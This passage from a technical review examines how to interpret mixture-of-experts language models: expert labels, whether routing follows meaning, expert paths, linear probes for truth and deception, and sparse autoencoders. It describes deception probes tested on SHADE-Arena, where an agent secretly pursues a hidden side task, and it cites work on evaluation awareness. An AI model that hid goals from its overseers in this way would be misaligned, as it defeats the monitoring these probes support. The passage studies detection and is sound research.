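| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The method of Herbst and colleagues scores 0.31 on OLMoE here, whereas most of their own scores for three models, including OLMoE, were above 0.8. The two sets of numbers are not comparable. If a fraction p of the passages are positive, a scorer that always answers "active" has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so

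F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A label that fits every passage has an F1 score of 0.67 on the balanced test that Herbst and colleagues used, but only 0.26 when 15% of the passages are positive. The share of positive passages also affects the score of a useful label. A label that fits 80% of the positive passages and wrongly fits 10% of the others has an F1 score of 0.84 on the balanced test and 0.68 when 15% of the passages are positive.

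The tests also chose their positive passages differently. Herbst and colleagues drew theirs from the expert's strongest writes, while Lasy and colleagues used passages in which the router had selected the expert. The scorer in the later test was stricter and rejected passages that merely shared a word with the description.

The ranking of methods can depend on the share of positive passages. On gpt-oss-20b, RouterInterp averaged 0.47 precision and 0.64 recall. A simpler method, which writes descriptions from the passages with the highest gate weights, averaged 0.30 precision and 0.81 recall. On a test with equal numbers of positive and negative passages, these figures would give F1 scores of about 0.72 for RouterInterp and 0.76 for the simpler method. This conversion is rough because it uses averages over many experts, but it suggests that RouterInterp's advantage on this model comes from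 accepting fewer wrong passages, which matters more when positives are rare.

Each expert processes about one in eight tokens, so positives are fairly rare among individual tokens. But if routing were independent for each token, only 1.4% of 32-token passages would never use a given expert. The negative passages in this test never use the expert, so they may be unusual text that is easy to tell apart from the positive passages.

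Lasy and colleagues also checked the scorer against people on 150 examples. Two people agreed with each other 81% of the time, and the scorer agreed with people 86% of the time. So the scores seem to reflect how well a human reader could use the descriptions, at least for the one layer they checked.

### Does routing follow meaning?

A router could seem to choose experts by a word's meaning when it is only responding to particular tokens. To test this, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, ran two experiments on models with over 100 billion parameters. In the first, they compared the experts selected for a word in pairs of sentences that used it in the same sense or in different senses. In the second, they kept the sentence and replaced the word with one of similar or dissimilar meaning.

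Expert overlap across these conditions gave statistically significant evidence that meaning affects routing. Sentences that use "bank" in different senses usually differ in topic too, so the first experiment cannot separate the effect of sense from that of topic. The second holds the surrounding text constant but has to change the token. Significance does not measure how much of the routing depends on meaning.

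The same-sense pairs show how much overlap to expect when the meaning doesn't change. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) has no such comparison in its example. It reports that "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank" shared 14% of experts at the first two routing steps and 33% at the third. These are Jaccard overlaps, the number of shared experts divided by the number used by either token. If each token used four experts, sharing one would give 14% and sharing two would give 33%. The paper concludes that routing is "genuinely semantic", but "bank" in two sentences about rivers might also have shared only one or two experts.

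Lasy and colleagues provide broader evidence that context matters. They tried to predict which experts would run, first from the current token alone and then from SAE features of the residual stream. With the SAE features, F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.74 in layer 11 of OLMoE and from 0.30 to 0.73 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. So token identity explains a good deal of the routing in OLMoE and much less in the middle of gpt-oss-20b.

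In gpt-oss-20b, the score from the token alone was 0.47 in layer 4, fell to 0.30 in layer 12 and rose to 0.37 in layer 20. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern using probes, with routers depending least on surface features in the middle layers. The pattern is more convincing because the two groups used different methods.

### Sequences of experts

Ye and colleagues accept that individual experts are polysemantic and study expert paths instead. A token's expert path is the list of its top-scoring experts over several layers. They suggest that each layer sorts tokens broadly and in a different way from the other layers, so the full path can identify something specific.

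A plot of 500 paths through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B shows colons following visibly different routes when they introduce a type in code, introduce a list or explanation, or separate hours from minutes. But type annotations appear in code and introductory colons in ordinary prose, so the router may be responding to the kind of text rather than to the colon's function. Comparing type annotations with colons in Python dictionaries would change only the function and keep the kind of text the same. Language models wrote all the sentences, which may make each group more uniform than natural text.

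In earlier work, *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) found that paths predicted a token's part of speech accurately in six MoE models. However, many words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a path that reflected only the token's identity would also predict it well. Testing on words such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb, would be more informative.

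In their main experiment, Ye and colleagues recorded paths through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens with identical paths often had related meanings. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese term for blood lipids and the Spanish word for fat. Ye and colleagues describe these as representative of thousands of coherent groups.

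There are 32 possible top experts in each of the nine layers, so the number of possible paths is

32⁹ ≈ 3.5 × 10¹³

That is about 3.5 million paths for every token in the sample. If the top experts were random, we would expect only one or two pairs of tokens to share a path, so thousands of shared paths are strong evidence of structure.

However, with so many possible paths, two tokens end up in the same group only if the model treats them very similarly in all nine layers. Almost any classification this fine would produce coherent groups, and a path that only one token takes is trivially monosemantic. We also need to know how many tokens belong to a group at all, which Ye and colleagues do not report. Five thousand groups of 20 tokens, for example, would cover only 1% of the sample.

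A concept can be spread over many paths even when each path has a consistent meaning. Tokens about cholesterol, for example, could take hundreds of different paths, and someone who wanted to find every mention of cholesterol would need to know all of them.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the router-visible part of the stream is responsible for these groups. Real expert paths exist only for the part that the router reads, so they used 32 k-means clusters per layer in place of experts. They clustered tokens by the visible part, the blind part or the whole stream, and grouped tokens that shared a cluster in all nine layers. Ten tokens sampled from a group included on average 4.3 distinct tokens for the visible part, 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the whole stream.

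So groups from the visible part bring together different words, while groups from the blind part mostly repeat one word. This is consistent with routing that depends more on function than on wording, but the numbers come from k-means clusters, not actual expert paths. At least 95% of the groups were interpretable in all three cases, so coherence doesn't distinguish the visible part. As with the probes, a comparison with a random subspace of the same size would show whether the visible part's low dimension contributes to the variety.

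Another limitation is that a path includes only the top expert in each layer, while gpt-oss-20b selects four. Two tokens with the same path could differ in the other three experts in every layer. The top expert may have only slightly more than a quarter of the total gate weight, so the path can leave out most of the computation. Including all four experts would give 35,960 combinations per layer and about 10⁴¹ over nine layers. Exact matches would then be extremely rare, so researchers would have to measure partial overlap instead.

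Two tokens can also take different paths when the model computes nearly the same thing for both. A tiny difference in the residual stream can change which expert ranks first if the top two have nearly equal scores. If two almost identical tokens had an independent 5% chance of such a swap in each layer, they would take the same path through nine layers only 63% of the time.

### Where the accounts conflict

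This section's results can differ from the previous section's probing results without contradicting them, because the probing results concern neurons and these concern experts or sequences of experts. An OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons, so even if each neuron responded to a single concept, the expert could respond to a thousand unrelated ones. Herbst and colleagues expect experts to be coherent because they also assume that the router sends each expert related tokens, an assumption that Lasy and colleagues dispute.

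The two groups studied the same model but disagree about whether a short label can describe a whole expert. The evidence favours Lasy and colleagues when the label has to cover the full range of tokens an expert receives. When they used the strongest-write method on OLMoE, 19% of the labels scored zero because they were too narrow. They also mention other studies that found experts linked to particular languages, tasks or refusals, and point out that an expert involved in Spanish text may do many other things.

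The short labels could still capture most of an expert's effect. If the role-playing expert writes almost nothing to the residual stream on ordinary text, its label describes what it contributes, even though few of its tokens fit the label. One could test this by summing g_i‖E_i(x)‖ over all the expert's tokens and measuring how much of the total comes from tokens that fit the label.

Both groups could also be right if an expert applies a similar operation to very different inputs. Lasy and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it to future work. One could test it by comparing what the expert writes to the residual stream for its different SAE features. If its writes for preprocessor directives and for spices point in similar directions, the expert applies a similar operation to both, whereas unrelated directions would mean it performs different operations.

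A path through several experts can be monosemantic even if each expert is polysemantic. Suppose one expert handles injuries and electronic components, and an expert in the next layer handles injuries and brand names. A token routed to both is probably about an injury, although we couldn't infer that from either expert alone. This works only if successive layers group tokens differently. If the second expert also handled injuries and electronic components, knowing that the token visited it would not help us tell the two topics apart. Researchers could check this by measuring how much each additional layer of a path narrows down the SAE features active on the path's tokens.

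## Probing for concepts in dense and mixture-of-experts models

Even if researchers can't tie a concept to one expert or path, a probe may still find it in the residual stream, because every expert adds its output there. Such probes can monitor a running model for deception or harmful requests using little compute. A probe designed for dense models runs on an MoE model without changes, but its score may mean something different.

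### Why the same score can mean something different

A linear probe takes the residual stream vector r at one token and computes

P(concept) = σ(w·r + b)

where σ is the logistic function, w is a learned direction and b a learned constant. It needs one vector of fixed length per token, and every token in an MoE model has one, whichever experts processed it.

Since the residual stream r is a sum of updates, the probe's score w·r is also a sum, which includes a term g_i w·E_i(x) for each expert that ran in each earlier layer. Training finds a direction w that works on average over the routes in the training data, so the share of tokens on each route affects what the probe learns.

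The effect is easiest to see in probes that use the difference between two averages. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) builds its probes this way, subtracting average activations in deployment from average activations in testing. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average vectors for positives and negatives, and let m₁ρ and m₀ρ be the same averages over tokens that took route ρ. If every route has some of both,

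m₁ − m₀ = Σ p(ρ|1) (m₁ρ − m₀ρ) + Σ [p(ρ|1) − p(ρ|0)] m₀ρ

The within-route sum, on the left, compares positives with negatives that took the same route. The between-route sum, on the right, depends on how often each class takes each route, and it can be large even if no expert represents the concept.

A dense model has only one route, so its between-route sum is zero. A similar problem can still arise if ρ stands for the text's topic, since the positive and negative examples may come from different topics. In an MoE model, tokens in different groups also pass through different parameters, and the software can record each token's group.

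### Four places to probe

The table uses the sizes of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the share of missing tokens assumes an expert with an average load.

| Place | Numbers per token | Missing tokens | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 2,048 | None | Can a probe read the concept from everything written so far? |
| Summed MoE output | 2,048 | None | Does this layer's update carry the concept? |
| One expert's neurons | 768 | About 94% | Among the tokens this expert receives, do its neurons separate the classes? |
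| Router scores | 128 | None | How well does routing alone predict the concept? |

A probe on a layer's update can do much worse than a probe on the residual stream, because the layer doesn't have to repeat what the stream already contains. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared attention outputs with the stream in several models. In the middle layers, probes for a word's dictionary form were right about 20–40% of the time on attention outputs and 60–90% on the stream. Probes on MoE outputs could also do worse than probes on the stream.

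A high probe score on an MoE layer's output doesn't prove that the layer computed the concept. The output is a function of the layer's input, so the experts may only be passing on information that an earlier layer wrote to the residual stream.

Published probes also read activations at slightly different points. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reads the stream before attention, whereas *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) takes each layer's vector before the residual connection. In an MoE model, the stream just before a routed layer contains nothing from that layer's experts, so moving the probe by even half a layer changes which experts can contribute to its score.

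The main difficulty in probing one expert's neurons is that they have no activations for tokens the router doesn't send to that expert. Filling the gaps with zeros would give every token a vector, but the probe could then use the zeros to detect which tokens were sent elsewhere. The k-sparse probes described earlier leave those tokens out. They are also better suited to neurons than to the residual stream. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that there is no reason to expect concepts to line up with single coordinates in the stream.

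Router scores are the most restricted of the four inputs. A linear probe with weights a on the scores Rx computes

a·(Rx) = (Rᵀa)·x

so it is also a linear probe on the router's input x, with a direction that must lie in the router-visible part. Without a penalty on its weights, an unrestricted linear probe on x can always fit the training data at least as well. If the router scores do better on new data, the likely reason is that a probe with 128 weights overfits less than one with 2,048.

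### One concept written in two directions

Suppose expert A processes 80% of the positive tokens and writes the concept along a unit vector u, while expert B processes the other 20% and writes it along a perpendicular unit vector v. There is no noise, and negative tokens have no component along u or v.

A probe that reads only u, with a threshold of 0.5, finds all of A's positives and none of B's, so its recall is 0.8. If the text changes so that A processes 30% of positives and B processes 70%, recall falls to 0.3, even though both experts are unchanged and still write the concept perfectly.

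Many studies report AUROC instead of recall. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counted as half, so random guessing gives 0.5. The probe on u has an AUROC of 0.9 before the change and 0.65 after it.

A probe with the direction u + v finds every positive in both cases, whatever the mix of experts, because each positive scores 1 whichever expert wrote it. Logistic regression can learn this direction if it sees enough of B's tokens. With 2,500 training positives, about 500 would come from B, but with 16, only about three would.

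A difference-of-averages probe has the direction 0.8u + 0.2v. A's positives score 0.8, B's score 0.2, and the midpoint between the two class averages is 0.34. With its threshold at that midpoint, the probe still misses all of B's positives, even though its direction includes v. A lower threshold would fix this, as long as noise didn't push many negatives above it.

If B writes along −u instead of v, the positives lie on both sides of the negatives, so no linear probe with a single threshold can separate them. A nonlinear probe or a separate linear probe for each expert could.

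Dense models could have the same problem, because two groups of neurons in a layer could write the same concept in different directions for different kinds of text. The problem is easier to detect in an MoE model, where researchers can measure recall separately for the tokens each expert processed.

### When the route stands in for the concept

Routing can also make a probe look better than it is. Suppose expert A adds the same vector c to every token it receives, and the router sends it 90% of tokens with the concept and 10% of tokens without it. A probe that detects only c has an AUROC of 0.9. Among tokens routed to A, its AUROC is 0.5, because it detects routing to A rather than the concept.

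For this to happen in practice, routes must be correlated with the concepts that researchers probe for. The word-sense comparison described earlier points to such a correlation. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, ran a version of it on 1,000 pairs of sentences and corrected the overlap between experts for chance:

score = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

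DeepSeek-R1 selects 8 of 256 routed experts in a layer, so two random routes would share 0.25 experts on average. Sharing four experts therefore gives a score of 0.48. Mixtral 8x7B selects 2 of 8 experts, so two random routes would share 0.5 on average, and sharing one expert gives a score of 0.33.

In DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models, expert overlap was significantly higher when the word had the same sense. The difference was larger in the middle layers and in larger models. A probe for the financial sense of "bank" could therefore get some of its score from routing. Olson and colleagues did not train concept probes on the residual stream, so the size of this effect is unknown.

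Removing the router-visible part from the stream would not solve the problem, because a probe on the router-blind part could still pick up the route through correlated features, as the probes of Ye and colleagues did.

A more direct control is to compare tokens within a route. Researchers can compute AUROC over only the positive-negative pairs with the same top expert in a chosen layer, rather than over all positive-negative pairs. This would show that the probe on c has learned nothing about the concept. Requiring an identical set of experts would be stricter, but each OLMoE layer has billions of possible sets, so few pairs would be left.

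### Router weights as text embeddings

In *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model For Free*, Li and Zhou (2024) tested how much information routing alone carries by using it to represent whole texts. For the last token of a text, they applied a softmax to the scores of all the experts in each layer and joined the results into one vector. In OLMoE, this gives 16 × 64 = 1,024 numbers. They compared this vector with the same token's hidden state, meaning the residual stream after the last layer.

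They also combined the two by adding the similarities between texts that each one gives:

sim = sim_hidden + α sim_router

where α sets the weight on routing. The table shows average scores over six kinds of task, including classification, clustering and judging whether two sentences mean the same. The prompt asks the model to sum up the text in one word.

| Model | Prompt | Hidden state | Router weights | Combined |
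|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | No | 35.4 | 35.9 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | Yes | 42.3 | 44.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | No | 35.2 | 29.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Yes | 51.7 | 42.1 | 55.0 |
| OLMoE | No | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.7 |
| OLMoE | Yes | 53.7 | 42.4 | 55.2 |

Router weights carry a good deal of information about a text. With the prompt, however, they score well below the hidden state in two of the three models. On classification, the task closest to concept probing, the hidden state scored 58–59 with the prompt and router weights scored 45–50. Combining the two gave 57–60, almost the same as the hidden state alone.

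Li and Zhou conclude that router weights complement the hidden state, but they took the router weights from every layer and the hidden state only from the last. The gain may therefore come from the earlier layers and have little to do with routing. They also tried averaging the hidden state over layers, which scored 55.0 on sentence similarity in DeepSeekMoE, compared with 60.4 for the last layer and 61.2 for router weights. But averaging mixes the layers, which the router vector keeps separate. A fairer comparison would project each layer's residual stream onto 64 random directions and concatenate the results.

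The correlation analysis is also weaker evidence than it looks. Similarities from router weights and from hidden states had an average correlation of 0.51, but hidden states under two different prompts correlated at only 0.52. Switching to router weights therefore changed the results about as much as rewording the prompt.

Router weights were more stable between prompts, with a correlation of 0.63. This may be because routing strips away surface features and leaves the core meaning, as Ye and colleagues suggest. Using many layers could also make the similarities more stable, and a comparison with the random directions would test that explanation too.

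### Truth probes on MoE models

No published study appears to compare concept probes on the residual streams of a dense model and an MoE model trained on the same data. The closest comparison is in an appendix to *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), a study mainly of dense models.

Their truth dataset pairs short factual statements that differ only in the answer, such as whether a man served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps. The probe is a logistic regression on the last token's vector at one layer. They trained it on up to a million labelled statements, tested it on 36,000 others, and reported its error as 1 − AUROC.

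In each family of dense models, the error with a million labels fell as a power of the number of parameters N:

E(N) = A N^(−α)

This curve gives a prediction for a dense model of any size in the family. Wu and Wei compared two MoE models with the predictions for dense models whose size matches their total or active parameter count. Three other MoE models had no dense family to compare with.

| MoE model | Probe error | Dense, same total | Dense, same active |
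|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 0.044 | 0.028 | 0.089 |
| Gemma-4 26B-A4B | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.131 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano 30B-A3B | 0.058 | – | – |
| Nemotron-3.5 Lightning 30B-A3B | 0.070 | – | – |
| Kimi-Linear 48B-A3B | 0.092 | – | – |

The number after "A" in each name is the active parameter count in billions. Wu and Wei conclude that probing an MoE model gives results like those from a dense model with somewhat fewer parameters than the MoE model's total. Solving their formula for N gives a dense equivalent of about 13 billion parameters for the Qwen model and 15 billion for Gemma, or 38% and 59% of their total parameter counts.

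The Qwen figure is an extrapolation, because the curve is based on dense Qwen3.5 models with at most 9 billion parameters. A post-trained dense model with 27 billion parameters had an error of 0.036, while the curve predicts 0.032. Post-training lowered the error in the other families tested, so the curve may predict too low an error at large sizes. If so, the MoE model is closer to a dense model of the same total size than the table suggests.

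Training can matter as much as architecture. The error for OLMo-3 7B, a dense model, fell from 0.151 at the end of the first training stage to 0.105 at the end of the second, though its size did not change. The MoE and dense models in a family may have had different amounts of training. The error also varies widely among the three models without dense relatives, and Kimi-Linear has the most parameters but the highest error.

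A probe may have lower error on one model because that model has learned more facts, rather than because the concept has a cleaner direction in the residual stream. A probe can hardly classify a statement as true or false if the model hasn't learned the relevant fact, and models with more total parameters may learn more facts. This could explain why probes have lower error on MoE models than on dense models with the same number of active parameters. Testing only on facts that both models can recall would separate the two explanations.

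Wu and Wei also built datasets for sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection, but their MoE results cover truth only.

### Deception probes on MoE models

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, probed much larger MoE models for deception. They trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the model contradicts the earlier text, and tested them on SHADE-Arena, where an agent does an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another.

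After each of the agent's actions, the software added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. It scored the activations once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and took the difference. This removes anything that shifts both scores equally, which should include some of the effect of how earlier tokens were routed. It can't remove all of that effect, because the two answers are different tokens and may go to different experts.

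They compared four kinds of probe on nine models. The simplest was a set of linear probes, each reading one token at one layer, with their scores averaged. Another set replaced each linear probe with a small neural network. The two remaining probes combined information from many tokens and six layers. On the larger models, all four had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other, except on Kimi K3, an MoE model:

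| Probe on Kimi K3 | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, one token | 0.89 |
| Small neural network, one token | 0.94 |
| Many tokens and layers (both versions) | 0.98 |

The neural network reads the same token and layers as the linear probe, so its advantage suggests that one direction per layer misses part of the signal. We would expect this if different experts wrote the concept in conflicting directions. But a dense model could have the same problem, and the other large MoE models in the study, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Nemotron-3 Ultra, do not show the gap. Measuring the linear probe's recall separately for each expert would test whether conflicting experts explain the gap.

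Wu and Wei replaced the linear truth probe with a small neural network in 13 dense models and found no improvement on average. The two studies probed for different concepts, which may explain their different results, so they don't show that MoE models need nonlinear probes.

Hollinsworth and colleagues plotted their results against both total and active parameters, but they did not design the study to separate the two. In a test where a hint pushed models to change their answers, detection was weakest in the two models with the fewest active parameters, but in the truth results, total parameters seemed to matter more. Whether to match models by total or active parameters may therefore depend on the concept.

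### A proposed protocol for a fair comparison

Experiments on probes support several steps of the protocol proposed below, but no study appears to have tested the routing controls or the protocol as a whole.

The best pair of models to compare would share their training data, tokenizer and post-training, and differ only in whether the feed-forward layers are routed, much like the pair that Muennighoff and colleagues trained. If no such pair is available, researchers should compare the MoE model with two dense models from its family, one matched to its active parameter count and one to its total parameter count.

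Both models should receive the same labelled text and prompts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) studied 2,000 deception probes and found that system prompt design explained 70.6% of the variance in their performance, more than training data or layer choice. A small difference between chat templates could therefore hide an effect of architecture or be mistaken for one. Pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label also help, because a probe can't separate them by topic.

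Researchers should probe both models at the same place in the text. If the tokenizers differ, they can choose the token that ends at the same character in both models. They should also test an average over tokens, because the last token doesn't work equally well in every model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a last-token probe for whether the model was being tested worked best in the middle or late layers of five models, but in Nemotron3-49B it was near chance in most layers.

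Relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, is a reasonable starting point for aligning layers, but it isn't reliable. Wu and Wei found that truth was easiest to read at 64–80% of depth in the dense Qwen2.5 models they tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that the best layer for evaluation awareness was at a median depth of 46% across 35 models.

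How the residual stream changes with depth can also differ between MoE designs. *Training Communication-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Layer Re-Configuration* (2026) compared a standard MoE model with one that has fewer expert layers. The two reached similar loss, but the stream changed fairly smoothly in the standard model and in large steps in the other. Researchers should therefore probe the same number of evenly spaced depths in each model, choose the best depth on validation data, and report its score on separate test data. Reporting the scores at all probed depths would also show whether one model merely represents the concept earlier.

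Sample sizes need to match within each comparison. For a probe that reads all the layers of a dense model, Wu and Wei fitted the error with D labels as

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) B / (B + D√N)

where N is in billions and B is a constant, 3,400 for truth in Qwen2.5. For the 7B model, this gives an error of 0.14 with 10,000 labels and about 0.36 with 625, a sixteenth as many. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B receives about a sixteenth of the tokens, so a probe on its neurons could look much worse just because it had less data. The dense probe should then train on the same reduced set of tokens. On the residual stream, both models can use every token.

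Researchers should also standardise each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation in the training set. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on large weights, and a coordinate with small values needs a large weight to affect the prediction. Without standardisation, the same penalty can be mild in one model and severe in the other. Very large activations at the first token can distort the standard deviations, so it is best to leave that token out. Researchers should choose the penalty strength on validation data, separately for each model.

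Simple baselines show how much of the task is easy. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* compared its probes with classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens, and with random directions. For an MoE model, the baselines should also include a probe on the router scores from the probed layer and another on the experts selected in all earlier layers. If a probe on routing alone gives an AUROC of 0.93 and one on the residual stream gives 0.95, the stream probe may be learning little beyond the routing. A dense model has no router, but a probe on as many random directions from its stream as the MoE layer has router scores would show how well a probe can do with so few inputs.

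The last step is to test the probe on routes absent from its training data. Researchers could divide the experts in one layer into two groups, train the probe on tokens whose top expert is in one group, and test it on the other tokens. A probe that depends on the route, or reads only the direction that some experts use, should do worse on the test tokens.

Text that is routed to different experts is usually about a different topic too, and probes on dense models often fail on unfamiliar material. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained deception probes on a dense model and tested them on four other kinds of lie. The logistic regression probes had an average AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, although probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie averaged 0.93. Poor performance on new routes is therefore not enough to show that routing is the cause.

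The dense model can serve as the control. Researchers can split its tokens using the routes from the MoE model, so that both probes are tested on the same change of topic. If AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.80 in the MoE model and from 0.95 to 0.82 in the dense one, the change of topic probably explains most of the drop. If the dense probe's AUROC falls only to 0.94, routing is the more likely cause.

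## Sparse dictionaries for routed layers

A concept probe can only find a concept for which a researcher already has labelled examples. Sparse dictionaries such as SAEs and transcoders need no labels because they learn from the activations. Both work on MoE models without changes, but the dictionary's position in the layer determines how much information it gets about which experts the token was routed to.

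### Three places to train a dictionary

| Place | What the dictionary receives | Information about the route |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | The sum of everything written so far | Whatever traces the route left in the sum |
| Summed MoE output | One layer's update | Whatever the update reveals about the experts behind it |
| Each expert's output | One vector per selected expert | The expert behind each vector, if the software keeps the labels |

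The residual stream just before an MoE layer contains everything the router uses, so an SAE trained there could in principle represent the causes of routing. Lasy and colleagues rely on this when they explain experts through SAE features. But an SAE never reproduces the stream exactly, and the part it loses may affect routing. If every dimension of the stream had the same variance, an SAE for Qwen3-30B-A3B could lose everything the router uses and still explain 94% of the variance. Researchers can check for this by running the router on the reconstructed vector and counting how many of the original experts it still selects.

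An SAE trained on the summed output of the experts may learn directions that no single expert writes. Suppose two experts nearly always run together, and one writes (1, 0) while the other writes (0, 1). Training for sparsity will favor the single feature (1, 1), because it reconstructs the sum with one active feature instead of two.

A transcoder in the same place has an advantage because its input determines the route, but it must approximate all the experts with one set of weights. A plain ReLU transcoder's output is continuous, so it must be wrong near the points where the route changes and the true output jumps.

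Training on the separate expert outputs captures the route only if the software also passes on which expert produced each vector. Bistras and Johnson point out that a single dictionary treats unlabeled vectors from different experts as one population.

### Measuring reconstruction and sparsity

The usual measure of a dictionary's error is the fraction of variance unexplained,

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

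where x̂ is the reconstruction and x̄ the average activation. The explained variance is 1 − FVU, so a dictionary that always returns the average scores zero.

Massive activations can inflate an SAE's explained variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of dense models, therefore also reports the error outside the direction of greatest variance. If that direction held 90% of the variance, an SAE that reproduced only that direction would have an explained variance of 0.9 but would explain none of the remaining variance (an FVU of 1). The same check makes sense for MoE models with massive activations, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B.

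Explained variance means little without the number of active features per token, because a dictionary can nearly always reconstruct better by using more of them. A TopK SAE fixes this number directly. Other SAEs add a penalty to the training loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the feature activations, and a larger λ gives fewer active features. If all activations become c times as large, the squared error grows by a factor of c² but the penalty only by c, so λ must also be c times as large to keep the same balance. Values of λ for two models are therefore comparable only if their activations have the same scale.

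In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), the root-mean-square size of the residual stream varied by a factor of up to about 34 across six models, and gpt-oss-20b had especially large activations. The SAEs for gpt-oss-20b used λ = 300 and 700, while the one for Gemma 4 26B-A4B used λ = 3. Differences in activation size can explain a factor of at most about 34, so the penalty relative to activation size was still at least about three times as strong for gpt-oss-20b as for Gemma.

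### SAEs on the residual stream

Several groups have trained SAEs on the residual streams of large MoE models. The table lists the main ones.

| Model | Layers | Features per SAE | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Several, including 3, 11, 15 and 23 | 131k | Not listed |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | All 48 | 32K | 50 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | All 48 | 128K | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | All 40 | 32K | 50 |
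| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | All 40 | 128K | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 28,672 | Not reported |

Andy Arditi trained the gpt-oss-20b SAEs, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, hosts them. According to Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b* (2025), the SAEs take the residual stream after each layer as input and use BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features per token over a batch, not the number for each individual token. The site offers automatic feature labels, but its configuration entry for the layer-15 SAE is empty, and its pages don't give the sparsity or reconstruction error.

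*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes 14 sets of SAEs that Qwen's developers trained for seven models, five dense and two MoE. They trained all of them with the same procedure, on samples of their pretraining data. The code on Qwen's model card encodes the residual stream after a layer without using the router's output. Neither the card nor the paper's description of training gives a reconstruction error.

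The release would still allow a fairly direct comparison of dense and MoE models. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B have residual streams of the same width, 2,048, and each has an SAE for every layer, with 32K features, 50 of them active per token. Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B form a second pair with the same settings. Researchers could measure the FVU of all four on the same text, at several relative depths. The MoE models are much larger, so a higher FVU in them would not prove that routing makes a stream harder to reconstruct.

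The developers also gave the MoE models wider SAEs to capture finer features. These SAEs have twice as many active features per token as the 32K versions, so any improvement could come from the width or the extra active features.

The training data for these SAEs excluded activations with extremely large norms, many of them at the first token, so the features may mean little there. The data also came from the base versions of both MoE models. According to the model card, using the SAEs on post-trained versions is reasonable in most situations. But post-training may change which experts process a token, so it would be wise to measure the error again for each expert's tokens, since an overall average can hide a high error on one expert. If the FVU is 0.5 on the 6% of tokens that go to one expert and 0.1 on the rest, the overall figure is only about 0.12, assuming equal variance in both groups.

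Olson and colleagues trained their DeepSeek-R1 SAE on the layer's input just before the router. They collected 200,000 tokens of the model's reasoning over 100 steps of a single game, in which the player tunes crystals to start a reactor. That is about seven tokens for each of the SAE's 28,672 features. The 30,000 training steps, with 4,096 activations each, went through the data about 600 times. An SAE of this size could memorise much of such a small dataset, and Olson and colleagues do not report its error on other text.

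Olson and colleagues used the features to look for experts that specialise in kinds of reasoning. One feature was active on "hypothesis", "definitely", "perform" and "analyzing", and the same five experts (11, 15, 81, 89 and 90) were the most common for all four words. They conclude that experts specialise by thought process. But their appendix lists the same five experts for "helps", "parameter" and "positions", which belong to a different feature. The router may select these experts for most of the game's text. The comparison needs a baseline of how often the router selects each expert when the feature is inactive.

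### One dictionary per expert

Bistras and Johnson use the route directly. They trained dictionaries on the 15th of 30 layers in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which selects 8 of 128 routed experts, and gave each routed expert a small dictionary, or bank, of its own. For each token, the method works as follows:

1. The model's own router, which stays frozen, selects eight experts.
2. The software opens the eight matching banks and ignores the other 120. Each bank has 512 features, so the token has 4,096 candidate features out of 65,536.
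3. Each open bank computes activations for its 512 features and keeps the four largest.
4. The bank's decoder turns those four activations into an approximation of its expert's output.

For expert i this gives

ŷ_i = D_i TopK₄(ReLU(C_i u + b_i))

where u is the bank's input, C_i and b_i are its encoder weights and biases, and D_i holds the features' output directions. At most 32 features are active per token.

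Bistras and Johnson trained two versions. In the SAE, u is the expert's output, which the bank reconstructs. In the transcoder, u is the layer's input x, and the bank predicts the expert's output from it. In both cases, the training loss multiplies each expert's error by its gate weight, so errors count for more when the expert has more influence.

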